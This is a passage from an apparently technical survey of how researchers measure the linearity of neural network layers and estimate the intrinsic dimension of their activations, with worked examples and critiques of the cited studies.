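2. Find the affine map T that would turn a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of X into one with the mean and covariance of Y at the least cost. It has a closed form, T(x) = Ax + b, with A = Σ_Y^½ (Σ_Y^½ Σ_X Σ_Y^½)^(−½) Σ_Y^½ and b = μ_Y − Aμ_X.
3. Apply T to the real inputs and measure the Wasserstein distance W₂ between the clouds T(X) and Y. This means pairing the points of one cloud with those of the other so that the mean squared distance is as small as possible, and taking the square root.
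4. Normalise the result:

ρ = 1 − W₂(T(X), Y) / √(2 Tr Σ_Y).

Tr Σ_Y is the sum of the output variances, and √(2 Tr Σ_Y) is the distance that random pairing would give, so the score lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the activation function only stretches and shifts its inputs, as ReLU does when they are all positive.

Bouniot and colleagues give two reasons for preferring this score to R². First, regression finds the best linear estimator, whereas T is the optimal way to align the two distributions. Second, their score always lies between 0 and 1, while R² has no lower bound. They also report that the correlation between the two measures averaged only 0.14 across families of networks, ranging from −0.48 for ResNets to 0.85 for DenseNets.

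These reasons are weaker than they look. R² falls below zero only on new data or when the fit leaves out the constant. And for a single unit with an increasing activation function, the two scores contain the same information. The cheapest pairing then matches each input with its own output, and the formula reduces to

ρ = 1 − √(1 − r),

where r is the correlation between input and output, and r² is R². Each unit of the circle example has r ≈ 0.92 and a score of 0.71. A ReLU with Gaussian inputs centred on zero has an R² of 0.73 and a score of 0.62.

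The disagreement must therefore come from handling many units together. One possible cause is sample size, since Bouniot and colleagues processed images in batches of 512 and some ResNet layers have 2,048 channels. With fewer images than channels, an ordinary regression would give a perfect R² however nonlinear the activation function was. For their own score, they stabilised the covariance estimates with a standard shrinkage method, which the supplement to *From Alexnet to Transformers* shows is necessary when channels outnumber samples.

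In several dimensions, the Wasserstein distance can also miss nonlinearity, because it compares the clouds of points and ignores which input produced which output. For example, doubling the angle of every point on the circle sends (cos t, sin t) to (cos 2t, sin 2t). The output cloud is the same circle, so T is the identity, the distance is zero and the score is a perfect 1, even though the best affine fit has an R² of 0. An increasing function applied to each unit separately cannot rearrange points like this, but a whole layer can, so the score is reliable only for activation functions.

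### What the affinity score found in image networks

Bouniot and colleagues computed the score for every activation function in well-known networks from 2012 to 2022, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They call a network's list of scores its non-linearity signature. Leading networks tended to become more linear until 2020. AlexNet (2012) had similar scores in all its layers, and the VGG networks varied only slightly more. GoogLeNet (2014) had scores between 0.6 and 0.9, and some layers in later designs scored higher. Vision transformers, which arrived in 2020, reversed the trend and were the most nonlinear networks in the study. Swin and ConvNeXt, two later designs that combined ideas from transformers and convolutional networks, had signatures similar to those of AlexNet and VGG.

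In ResNets, whose residual connections add a block's input to its output, activation functions placed just after the addition scored close to 1, while those inside the blocks scored much lower. Bouniot and colleagues compared a 20-layer network trained with and without residual connections and found that the connections produced this split. This is probably because the value carried forward has already passed through an earlier ReLU and is not negative, so the next ReLU changes little.

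In networks that predate transformers, a wider spread of scores in the signature went with higher accuracy, while in later networks the median or minimum score was the better predictor. These relationships could easily be due to chance, because Bouniot and colleagues chose the best predictor for each family after comparing several, and each family had only five to nine networks.

The score also covers only activation functions, one at a time, so a signature made of activation functions would miss any other nonlinear operations in the network. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a small language model, with about 34 million parameters, that performed almost as well without its activation function. The model still had two other nonlinear operations: it multiplied two sets of activations together and rescaled its activations by their overall size.

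### The nonlinearity coefficient

Scores for single layers don't say how nonlinear the layers are in combination. Philipp and Carbonell (2018), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, proposed a measure that applies to a whole network f or any part of it. It uses the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of slopes that describes how each output responds to a small change in each input near x:

NLC = √( E[Tr(J(x) Σ_x J(x)ᵀ)] / Tr Σ_f ),

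where Σ_x and Σ_f are the covariances of the inputs and outputs. The numerator is the variance the outputs would have if the slopes at one point held everywhere, averaged over the data. The denominator is the variance they really have. An affine map has the same slopes everywhere, so the two are equal and the coefficient is 1. A function that oscillates has steep slopes but stays within a narrow range, which makes the coefficient large. In the circle example, two units are active for almost every input, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 4 × 0.149, so the coefficient is about 1.30.

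Philipp and Carbonell computed the coefficient for 750 randomly designed, fully connected networks before training, then trained each one at 40 different learning rates. Only networks whose initial coefficient was between about 1 and 3 reached the lowest test errors. Some networks with very high values learned their training data perfectly but did badly on new data.

A network can be extremely nonlinear even if an affine map fits each of its layers well. With Gaussian inputs, one layer of ReLUs has a nonlinearity coefficient of 1.211. If coefficients multiply from layer to layer, 48 such layers should have a coefficient of 1.211⁴⁸, or about 9,800. Philipp and Carbonell measured about 7,400 in 49-layer ReLU networks with normalised activations. For tanh, a smoother activation function, the coefficient was only 1.085 per layer but about 60 for the whole network. These networks were untrained,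 so the figures may not hold after training.

The coefficient seems to be usable for ReLU networks, although Bouniot and colleagues object that it needs a differentiable network, which would rule out most of them. ReLU has a well-defined slope everywhere except at zero, and Philipp and Carbonell computed the coefficient for ReLU networks. A more serious problem is that a nonlinear function can have a coefficient below 1. Suppose the data form two tight clusters and the function takes a different constant value on each. All the slopes are zero, so the coefficient is zero, yet an affine map would fit the same outputs almost perfectly.

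### Making a network linear and watching its accuracy

These numbers don't measure whether the network needs its nonlinearity for its task. To test this, Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff (2023), in *Nonlinear Advantage*, replaced each ReLU in a trained network with a function that leaves positive values alone and multiplies negative values by a slope α, with a separate slope for each channel. At α = 0 this function is ReLU, and at α = 1 it returns its input unchanged, so the unit is linear. They then continued training with an added penalty proportional to the sum of |1 − α|^½, which pushes slopes towards 1, and fixed each slope at 1 once it passed 0.99.

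The networks lost surprisingly little accuracy. A 56-layer ResNet went from 92.7 to 89.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 69.9 to 68.3 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. To measure the remaining nonlinearity, Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff followed random paths through the network from input to output and counted the nonlinear units on each one. One version of the ResNet reached 90.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 with an average of 2.7 nonlinear units per path. The average for the original network is also below 56, because a random path takes the shortcut around a block half the time. Networks of different initial depths ended up with similar averages, and networks kept more nonlinear units on harder tasks.

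Networks did better when about 80 per cent of their channels were made linear later in training, and the first 15 passes through the data made the largest difference. New networks trained from scratch with the same channels linear did about as well on CIFAR-10 as the networks linearised after training. On CIFAR-100 they did worse, with an accuracy of 66.8 per cent instead of 68.3 for the ResNet and 45.3 instead of 54.8 for a version without residual connections. So part of the nonlinearity in a trained network may help it learn but not be needed afterwards.

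The experiment shows that training can turn the network into a more linear one that does the task almost as well. Because the weights kept changing along with the slopes, it doesn't show that the original network was nearly linear.

Even a tiny departure from linearity can be enough for a task if later layers amplify it. If all four units of the circle example have slope α, then h₁ + h₂ equals (1 − α)|u| and h₃ + h₄ equals (1 − α)|v|. At α = 0.9, the best affine map has an R² of 0.9995, but h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ is still positive for exactly the inputs with xy > 0. This stops being true only when α reaches 1.

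### Near-perfect scores between transformer layers

The best-known claim of near-linearity comes from Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They took the vectors that a language model holds for each token before and after a layer, subtracted the means, and scaled each of the two tables to length 1, giving X̃ and Ỹ. Their linearity score is

1 − min ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖²,

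with the minimum taken over all matrices A. They present it as a generalisation of Procrustes similarity, which allows only rotations and reflections. Because Ỹ is centred and has length 1, the score is simply the R² of an affine fit on the tokens used to make it. It was close to 1 in every model they tested, including versions of GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM, and they report a typical value of 0.99.

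The high linearity scores between consecutive layers come mostly from the residual stream. Each layer adds f(h) to its input h, so the next layer receives h + f(h). Suppose f(h) is a tenth as long as h and no affine map of h can predict any of it. Copying h forward still explains 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99 per cent, of the variance. A layer can therefore score 0.99 even if its own computation is entirely nonlinear.

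Razzhigaev and colleagues recognised this problem. They found that the contributions were small compared with the stream, and that the scores fell considerably once they subtracted the layer's input from its output. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports the same imbalance in Llama 3.1 70B. The stream grew rapidly with depth, so later layers, except the last few, contributed relatively little.

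The correction also matters when comparing scores over the course of training. The ordinary score fell during pretraining in all the models Razzhigaev and colleagues examined. This could mean that the layers' computations became more nonlinear, or just that their contributions grew relative to the stream. Their fine-tuning result is easier to interpret because it uses the score without the copied input. That score rose in all seven models on all four tasks, by 0.004 to 0.38.

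Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026), in *MLLM-Microscope*, applied the score to two models that process both images and text, and found almost perfect linearity. Their text result is close to inevitable because they fitted maps between vectors of 4,096 numbers using only 1,563 text tokens, and a linear map can fit nearly anything when there are fewer tokens than dimensions. They used 21,964 tokens for images, but even with that many, a completely unpredictable output would score about 0.19 on the data used for the fit.

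They also report high scores with the copied input removed, but the printed formula does not remove it. The formula minimizes the distance between X̃A and Ỹ − X̃ over all matrices A. Adding the identity matrix to A turns this into the original problem, with the same minimum. The correction requires rescaling the layer's contribution, the difference between output and input, to length 1 before the fit, so that the score becomes a share of that contribution's variance.

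### Measuring the contribution alone

Later studies leave out the copied input and fit only what a layer adds. *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth* (2026) found that a linear map explained 97 per cent of the change made by the last layer of a 160-million-parameter model before training, but only 39 per cent after. Including the copied input would have hidden most of this drop.

In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) fitted an affine map to every MLP block of three small language models, GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, and computed R² on held-out tokens. Across the three models, R² ranged from 0.22 in GPT-2's ninth block to 0.996 in its third, with no steady trend over depth. The pattern of R² across blocks was similar for encyclopedia articles, *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles, with correlations of at least 0.95 between texts.

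The highest overall R² was in GPT-2's third block, but it mostly reflected one output direction that varied far more than the rest and was almost perfectly linear. The median R² of the individual outputs was only 0.16. In Pythia's first block, the overall R² was 0.92 and the median was 0.89, so that block was close to affine in most directions. Reporting the median along with the overall R² takes little extra work and shows this difference.

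Stopping gradient descent too early can make a layer look less linear than it is. Whipp trained a linear layer by gradient descent to approximate GPT-2's second block, and after 3,000 steps it had an R² of about 0.25, while the exact least-squares solution had 0.95. Gradient descent needed around 50,000 steps to reach that value because the activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

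Whipp also put the affine maps into the models in place of the original blocks and measured perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text. (A perplexity of 40 corresponds to choosing evenly among 40 possible next tokens.) The result had little to do with R²:

| Model | Block | R² | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | first | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2 | second | 0.95 | 1.1 |
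| Pythia-160m | first | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia-160m | second | 0.45 | 63 |
| llama-160m | first | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m | fourth | 0.98 | 40 |
| llama-160m | eleventh | 0.56 | 8.8 |

Replacing llama-160m's first block with an affine map that explained 96 per cent of its variance nearly tripled the model's perplexity, from about 41. As in the circle example, the later layers depended on the small remainder that the map missed.

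In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) ran the replacement test on six larger or similar-sized models and found many layers that could be replaced with little increase in perplexity. In GPT-2 Large, no single replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7 per cent. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing any one of several middle layers raised it by less than 4 per cent, but replacing the first MLP raised it by 513 per cent. The effect also varied widely across tokens. At one layer of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase in a token's loss was 0.003, but one token in twenty had an increase of about 0.45 or more. An average over tokens can therefore make a layer look dispensable when it matters a great deal for a few of them.

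The effects of replacing single layers don't predict the effect of replacing several. Balogh replaced twelve middle layers of GPT-2 Medium with affine maps at once. Replacing any one of them alone had raised perplexity by at most 2.5 per cent, so replacing all twelve would raise it by at most about 34 per cent if the effects multiplied. It rose by 246 per cent. Further training of the rest of the model repaired some of the damage, and with only four layers replaced, the model ended up 13.5 per cent better than the original. Balogh concludes that the nonlinear computation in those layers had been harmful. But the unmodified model improved by 14.8 per cent with the same extra training. Only a version that learned to mix the affine and nonlinear computations did better, improving by 17.3 per cent.

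If replacing a block with an affine map barely hurts the model's performance, the block may be nearly affine, or its contribution may be too small to matter, as Balogh points out. Replacing the block with its average output would help distinguish the two. If that constant does as well as the affine map, the block is unimportant for that text, and the result is little evidence about whether it is linear.

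It is also unclear why models differ so much. Whipp argues that linearity is learned rather than determined by architecture, because GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and activation function but opposite profiles. Balogh attributes a similar gap to architecture. Pythia runs its attention and MLP components in parallel, while GPT-2 runs them in sequence, and the two models encode word positions differently. The models were also trained on different data. Whipp's comparison rules out the activation function as the whole explanation, but separating the effects of training and architecture would require models that differ in only one of them.

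We also don't know what the nonlinear remainder consists of. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived exact formulas for the best linear and quadratic approximations of an MLP, and the quadratic approximations explained over 95 per cent of the variance in the outputs of trained networks. Whipp added a limited set of quadratic terms, built from 16 products, to the affine map, and R² typically rose by less than 0.01. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a full quadratic function of 768 inputs has almost 300,000 different products.

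## Estimating the intrinsic dimension of activations

The intrinsic dimension (ID) of a layer's activations is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the shape they form. It is one way to describe that shape, whereas an affine fit describes what the layer does to its inputs. A long thread coiled in a room has an ID of 1, even though the coil extends in three directions, because the distance along the thread is enough to locate any point on it. Researchers have only a sample of activations and don't know the surface they lie on, so they estimate the ID from the distances between sample points.

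### From neighbour distances to a dimension

Much of the work on neural networks uses TwoNN, an estimator introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017). It estimates dimension using only the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ for each activation vector, where r₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and r₂ is the distance to the second nearest.

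Suppose that the points around a given activation vector fill d directions with constant density. The ball of radius r₂ around the vector has exactly one other point inside it, the nearest neighbour. Because the density is constant, that point is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of its radius, so the chance that the point lies within a distance r₂/m of the centre is (1/m)ᵈ. In that case μ is larger than m, which gives

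P(μ > m) = m^(−d).

The probability density of μ is therefore dμ^(−(d+1)) for μ ≥ 1.

The method's main advantage is that this formula does not depend on the density of the points. Points can be crowded in one part of the surface and sparse in another, as long as the density is roughly constant from each point out to its second neighbour. Curvature also matters little, because a small enough piece of a curved surface is nearly flat.

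To estimate d, take the ratios for all N points and treat them as independent. The log-likelihood of d is

N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln μᵢ.

Its slope, N/d − Σ ln μᵢ, is zero at

d = N / Σ ln μᵢ.

The estimate is one divided by the average of ln μ. If the average is 0.0556, the estimate is 1/0.0556 ≈ 18, and the second neighbour is typically only about 6 per cent farther away than the first. On a line, by contrast, half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first.

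With 2,000 points, an estimate of 18 has a standard error of 18/√2000, or about 0.4. The ratios aren't quite independent, because nearby points share neighbours, but *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) reports that using only non-overlapping groups of three points makes little difference. It also reports no significant loss of accuracy when TwoNN was tested on artificial data in a space of 100,000 dimensions. The number of units in a layer has no direct effect, since the method uses only distances between points.

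Facco and colleagues instead estimate d by plotting the observed ratios on logarithmic axes and measuring the slope, since taking logarithms of the formula for P(μ > m) gives a straight line through the origin with slope d. They leave out the largest 10 per cent of the ratios because a few extreme ones can ruin the fit. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many outliers, the slope was about 6 with all the ratios and 22 without the largest 10 per cent.

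### The circle before and after the ReLU layer

The inputs of the circle example lie on a closed curve, so their ID is 1, and the activations also lie on a closed curve. As long as the ReLU mask stays the same, the layer places |u| and |v| on two of its four axes, which leaves all distances unchanged. The activations therefore form four quarter-circles of radius 1, which meet at right angles at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°, where the mask changes. These corners affect the ratio μ only for points whose nearest neighbours lie on the other side of a corner, and a sample of a thousand contains very few such points. TwoNN therefore estimates an ID of about 1 both before and after the layer.

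This estimate is correct because the angle t is enough to locate any activation vector. But it does not reflect the effect of the ReLU, which bent the curve into four dimensions and made the property xy > 0 linearly readable. An ID measures linearity only when compared with the number of straight directions needed to represent the same activations.

### Sources of error

TwoNN works well up to an intrinsic dimension of about 20 but tends to underestimate higher dimensions, so Ansuini and colleagues treat their larger estimates as lower bounds. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025), a thesis completed in 2022, the estimate was 34 for 32,000 points spread evenly through a 50-dimensional cube, compared with 1.97 for a two-dimensional square.

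Points near the boundary of the data have no neighbours beyond it, which makes large values of μ more common and lowers the estimate. The share of points near the boundary grows with dimension. About 4 per cent of a square's area lies within a hundredth of a side length of the edge, compared with 64 per cent of the volume of a 50-dimensional cube. Facco and colleagues describe the error on cubes and Gaussian clouds as an overestimate, but Ansuini and colleagues, Doimo and a more recent study by Hadfield all find that TwoNN underestimates the dimension.

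*Noise and scale.* Suppose we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each of the four activations in the circle example. With 100 points, the average gap along the curve is about 0.06, so the noise is negligible and the estimate stays near 1. As the sample grows, the gaps shrink below the size of the noise. Each point's nearest neighbours then lie in all directions around it, and the estimate climbs towards 4, so more data gives a worse estimate of the curve's dimension.

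The standard check is to compute the estimate for all N points, then for random subsets of N/2, N/4 and so on, and look for a range of subset sizes over which it barely changes. Facco and colleagues tried this on 50,000 points from a plane, with slight noise in 20 other directions. The estimate levelled off at 2 for subsets of around 1,000 points, rose for larger subsets, and fell towards 1 for very small ones.

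Thinning can't always show why an estimate changes with sample size. If the estimate keeps rising with the number of points, noise may be inflating it in the larger samples, or the true dimension may be so high that the smaller samples underestimate it. Doimo found such a trend in ResNet152, an image classifier, using 90,000 images. The trend was strongest in the layers with the highest estimates, where both explanations are plausible.

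If two activation vectors are identical, the nearest-neighbour distance r₁ is zero, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ is infinite, and the maximum-likelihood estimate collapses to zero. Near-duplicates are more dangerous because they cause no obvious failure. Suppose 20 of 1,000 points with an ID of 18 are replaced by ten nearly identical pairs, and each of these points has a second neighbour 1,000 times as far away as its first. Each then contributes ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 to the sum of ln μ, and the estimate falls from 18 to about 5. Duplicates are therefore worth removing first. Leaving out the largest 10 per cent of the ratios, as Facco and colleagues do, would also solve the problem here. Thinning the data to a random tenth helps too, since it keeps both members of a given pair only about 1 per cent of the time.

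Clusters are harder to deal with because they are often a real part of the data. In the last layers of a classifier, images of the same class lie close together, so an image's two nearest neighbours usually belong to its own class. TwoNN then measures the variation within classes, not how the classes are arranged. The classes may also differ in dimension. Doimo found values from 13 to 29 for different classes in the output layer of ResNet152. When dimensions differ, a single estimate for the mixed data is lower than their average. If half the points have an ID of 10 and half have 30, the mean of ln μ is about 0.067, so the estimate is 15 rather than 20.

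### Other estimators

Levina and Bickel proposed an older estimator that uses more neighbours. For a point whose neighbours lie at distances r₁, r₂ and so on, it is

d = [ (1/k) Σ ln(r₍ₖ₊₁₎/rⱼ) ]⁻¹,

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours. (Doimo's thesis prints this formula without the logarithm.) Levina and Bickel averaged the results over all points. MacKay later showed that the likelihood calls for a harmonic mean, which means averaging the expressions in square brackets before taking the inverse. The difference can be large. If two points have bracketed values of 0.02 and 0.2, their separate estimates are 50 and 5. The ordinary mean is 27.5, but the harmonic mean is about 9. With k = 1 and the harmonic mean, the method is identical to TwoNN. Using more neighbours reduces random error, but the density must then be constant over a larger region.

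GRIDE, which Doimo developed with colleagues, studies larger scales without discarding data. It replaces μ with the ratio of the distance to the 2k-th neighbour to the distance to the k-th. Under the same assumptions as before, this ratio has the density

d(μᵈ − 1)^(k−1) / [ B(k, k) μ^((2k−1)d+1) ],

where B is the beta function, a standard normalising constant. For k = 1 this is the TwoNN formula. For larger k, a computer has to find the best d numerically, which takes a fraction of a second. Doimo compared the methods on a noisy one-dimensional spiral. At a scale where GRIDE gave 1.006, TwoNN on thinned data gave 1.3 and the Levina–Bickel estimator 1.48.

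GRIDE's error bars can exclude the true dimension. At k = 256, GRIDE gave 1.930 ± 0.001 for a data set with a true dimension of 2. As k grows, the error bars shrink, but the assumption of constant density becomes less accurate. Doimo recommends comparing the observed distribution of the ratios with the theoretical one, which at least reveals the worst failures.

With all these methods, the researcher has to choose the scale. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) presents ABIDE, a procedure that automates most of this choice.

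1. Start with the TwoNN estimate.
2. Around each point, enlarge the neighbourhood until a statistical test finds that the density is no longer constant.
3. Count the points in this neighbourhood and in a smaller ball with the same centre. If halving the radius leaves a quarter of the points, for instance, the dimension is 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new estimate until it stops changing.

Computing the volumes for the test requires the dimension, so the procedure has to be iterative. Someone still has to choose the test's threshold, and Di Noia and colleagues regard this choice as deciding how much of the variation to count as noise.

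Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, takes a different approach that does not use neighbours at all. Subtract the mean from the activation matrix and compute its singular values λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which measure how far the activations spread along each of their main directions. The Patnaik–Pearson dimension is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The formula gives m if the activations spread equally in m directions and not at all in the others, and it approaches 1 if one direction dominates. Hadfield arrived at it by estimating what TwoNN would give for a Gaussian cloud, using an approximate distribution of the distances between points. Strictly, this argument gives a formula with λᵢ² in place of λᵢ, because variances add up in squared distances.

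The approximation also hides an important difference between the two measures. Given enough points, TwoNN counts every direction in which a Gaussian cloud has any width, while the Patnaik–Pearson dimension gives narrow directions less weight. For one cloud of 1,000 points in a plane, Hadfield obtained a Patnaik–Pearson dimension of 1.51 and a TwoNN estimate of 1.94, and suggests thinking of the Patnaik–Pearson dimension as global and TwoNN as local.

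The Patnaik–Pearson dimension and the TwoNN estimate can differ greatly on curved data. In the circle example, the inputs spread equally along x and y, so their Patnaik–Pearson dimension is 2. That of the activations is about 3.1, because the ReLU layer bends the curve into additional directions. The Patnaik–Pearson dimension responds to this bending, which TwoNN ignores, but it does not estimate how many coordinates are needed to describe the curve.

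| Method | What it uses | What it assumes | Circle: inputs, activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | Two nearest neighbours | Constant density out to the second neighbour | 1, 1 |
| Levina–Bickel | k + 1 nearest neighbours | Constant density out to the last of them | 1, 1 |
| GRIDE | k-th and 2k-th neighbours | Constant density out to the 2k-th | 1, 1 |
| ABIDE | Counts of points in two balls | Constant density wherever the test detects no change | 1, 1 |
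| Patnaik–Pearson | Singular values | A Gaussian cloud with straight axes | 2, 3.1 |

### How the estimate changes with depth

Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets. They took 500 images from each of seven large categories, such as koalas and butterflies, and estimated each category's ID separately at selected layers. They treated all the feature maps of a layer as one long vector. In the VGG networks and ResNets, the average ID rose to between 100 and 120 at roughly 20 to 40 per cent of the network's depth, then fell towards the output. AlexNet had a smaller rise.

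A rise in the estimated dimension is surprising because these networks are piecewise affine. An affine map cannot raise the dimension of a surface, so the exact dimension of the data can never increase from one layer to the next. However, the data can vary noticeably in more directions at the scale of the distance between neighboring sample points.

An experiment with the MNIST handwritten digits supports this explanation. Ansuini and colleagues brightened each image by a random amount, applied equally to all its pixels. This gave the images one more way to vary, yet their estimated ID fell from about 13 to about 3, because the differences in brightness were much larger than all the others. A small network trained on the original digits showed no early rise in ID. When it was trained on the brightened digits, the rise appeared, and the network still classified about 98 per cent of images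 correctly. Early layers probably do something similar with ordinary photographs, suppressing large but irrelevant variations in brightness and contrast so that smaller variations affect the estimate.

We can be more confident that the peak exists than about its height. Each estimate used 450 images, and TwoNN underestimates dimensions in this range even with 32,000 points. The true peaks could be well above 120, and small differences between the peaks of two networks mean little.

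Training produces the peak. In VGG-16, the ID profile was nearly flat before training. After training, the ID kept rising from layer to layer even where the layers were getting smaller, so layer size doesn't explain the shape. Doimo followed ResNet152 through 90 passes over its training data. The peak formed within about the first 13 passes, and the rest of training mostly lowered the ID in the later layers.

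Transformers trained without labels have more varied profiles. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, 2023) studied ESM-2, which fills in missing parts of protein sequences, and Image GPT, which predicts the next pixel of an image. They averaged each layer's vectors over all positions to get one point per protein or image. They then kept a quarter of the points, a fraction within the range where the estimates were fairly stable. In a separate test, the density was constant, on average, over the six nearest neighbours, which is more than TwoNN requires.

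In three sizes of ESM-2, from 35 million to 3 billion parameters, the ID peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the network. It then dropped to between 5 and 7 for much of the remaining depth and rose again near the output. Valeriani and colleagues attribute the final rise to the task, which requires reconstructing the details of the input. Image GPT had early peaks of about 25, 28 and 32, and the two larger models also had a second, lower peak near the end. In a preliminary test, the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 had three peaks.

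Hadfield measured two language models with the Patnaik–Pearson dimension and found no early peak. In BERT, the dimension fell steadily from about 380 to 120. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it dropped from about 1,200 to 200 in the early layers, stayed there until about layer 20 of 28, and rose to about 500 at the end. These numbers are not comparable with TwoNN estimates. They also depend heavily on sample size. For BERT's input vectors, the dimension rose from 11 to 85 per cent of the layer's width as the sample grew from 100 to 10,000 tokens. Hadfield fed the models random tokens instead of real text, so the profiles may not reflect how the models process language.

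### Intrinsic dimension and accuracy

Ansuini and colleagues also estimated the ID of the last hidden layer of each of their 14 networks, this time using about 2,000 training images from all categories. The ID ranged from about 12 for ResNet152 to about 25 for AlexNet. It had a correlation of 0.94 with the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among the network's five best guesses. Among the five ResNets alone, the correlation was 0.99. This suggested that one could judge how well a network generalises without any test data.

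A correlation of 0.94 across 14 independent networks would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.98. But these networks belong to a few closely related families, so they are not independent. The deeper ResNets also had both lower error and lower ID, and anything else that changes with depth or design would correlate with error too, whether or not a low ID helps the network generalise.

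The link between ID and accuracy disappears when the architecture is held fixed. Ansuini and colleagues did 50 training runs of one version of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, each from different random starting weights, and found a correlation of −0.003. They point out that accuracy hardly varied between these runs, which left little to predict. That explanation is reasonable, but the result still doesn't support using ID to choose between training runs.

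Doimo compared 895 ImageNet classes within a single network, using the output layer of ResNet152, and found almost no relation between the ID of a class and how accurately the network classified its training images. The link that Collins and colleagues found across classes in VGG-19 doesn't contradict this result, because their measure is built from the network's own classification accuracy, while the ID depends only on where the activations lie.

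Memorisation seems to affect the ID, at least in extreme cases. When Ansuini and colleagues trained their small network on MNIST with shuffled labels, the ID rose in the second half of the network and almost reached 10, the number of output units, whereas it fell with the correct labels. This agrees with Collins and colleagues' results for random labels. A rising ID is less useful as a warning of overfitting during normal training. In VGG-16, the last hidden layer's ID dropped at first and then slowly increased, without substantial overfitting.

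A good classifier also doesn't need to reach any fixed minimum ID. A linear classifier can separate any number of classes placed at different points around a circle, which has an ID of 1. Ansuini and colleagues argue that an output layer that distinguishes 1,000 categories needs an ID of at least about 10, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, but this assumes that each coordinate can make only one yes-or-no distinction.

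Valeriani and colleagues used the ID to find the most useful layer within a model. For each protein, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours were distant evolutionary relatives, leaving out close relatives. The share was about 0.8 in the layers of ESM-2 with the lowest ID and about 0.4 in the last hidden layer. Searching for related proteins with a low-ID layer instead of the last layer improved accuracy by about 6 per cent, with no further training.

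In Image GPT, an image's neighbours were most likely to belong to its own class at about 40 per cent of the depth, where the two larger models had a minimum in intrinsic dimension (ID). The share of neighbours from the same class was 0.15, 0.27 and 0.35 in the small, medium and large models, although the ID there was about 22 in all three. The change in ID across layers therefore helped to locate a good layer, but the value of the ID did not show which model was better. In Llama 2, the ID had two minima, and sentences with the same sentiment were closest together at the first. Without labels, a researcher would not have known which minimum to choose.

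## Comparing intrinsic dimension with linear dimension

Activations with a low ID can lie on a flat sheet or a crumpled one. Researchers distinguish these cases by comparing the ID with the linear dimension. The two dimensions are equal if the activations fill a flat subspace, but the linear dimension is larger if they lie on a curved surface, because a curved surface doesn't fit in a flat subspace of its own dimension. In practice, the comparison is harder to interpret, because there are several ways to count linear dimensions and the measured ID and linear dimension can differ even for flat clouds of activations.

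### Counting straight directions

PCA yields a list of eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, in decreasing order. Each is the variance of the activations along one principal direction. The simplest count is the number of directions it takes to reach a chosen share of the total variance, often 90 or 99 per cent. Two other measures need no threshold. The participation ratio is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

and the entropy-based effective rank is

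exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is λᵢ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

Both give exactly m when the variance is equal in m directions and zero in the others. Both also discount narrow directions, the participation ratio more heavily, so it is never the larger of the two. (Hadfield's Patnaik–Pearson dimension has the same form as the participation ratio but uses singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Narrow directions therefore count for more in it.)

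When the eigenvalues fall off gradually, different measures of linear dimension give very different results, so a reported dimension means little unless the researcher states how it was counted. Suppose a layer has 1,000 directions with variances in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1000. Its participation ratio is about 34, its effective rank about 180, its 90 per cent count 473 and its 99 per cent count 928.

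In the circle example, the inputs have two eigenvalues of 0.5, and every linear measure gives 2. The activations have eigenvalues of about 0.25, 0.25, 0.091 and 0.004. The first two directions carry u and v, which are linear in the input, and hold 84 per cent of the variance. The third, created by the ReLU, carries |u| − |v|, whose sign determines whether xy > 0. Including this direction raises the 90 per cent count from 2 to 3, but an 80 per cent count would miss it and stay at 2. The participation ratio rises from 2 to about 2.65 and the effective rank from 2 to about 2.85. The ID is 1 before and after the layer.

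### What a gap between the two counts means

Suppose the linear dimension counts every direction with any variance at all. It can then never be smaller than the ID, and the two are equal if the activations fill a flat subspace. There is no limit on how much larger it can be. The closed curve

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos mt, sin mt)

has an ID of 1, because t is enough to locate any point on it, but its variance is equal in all 2m directions. With m = 100, a single curve takes up 200 straight directions.

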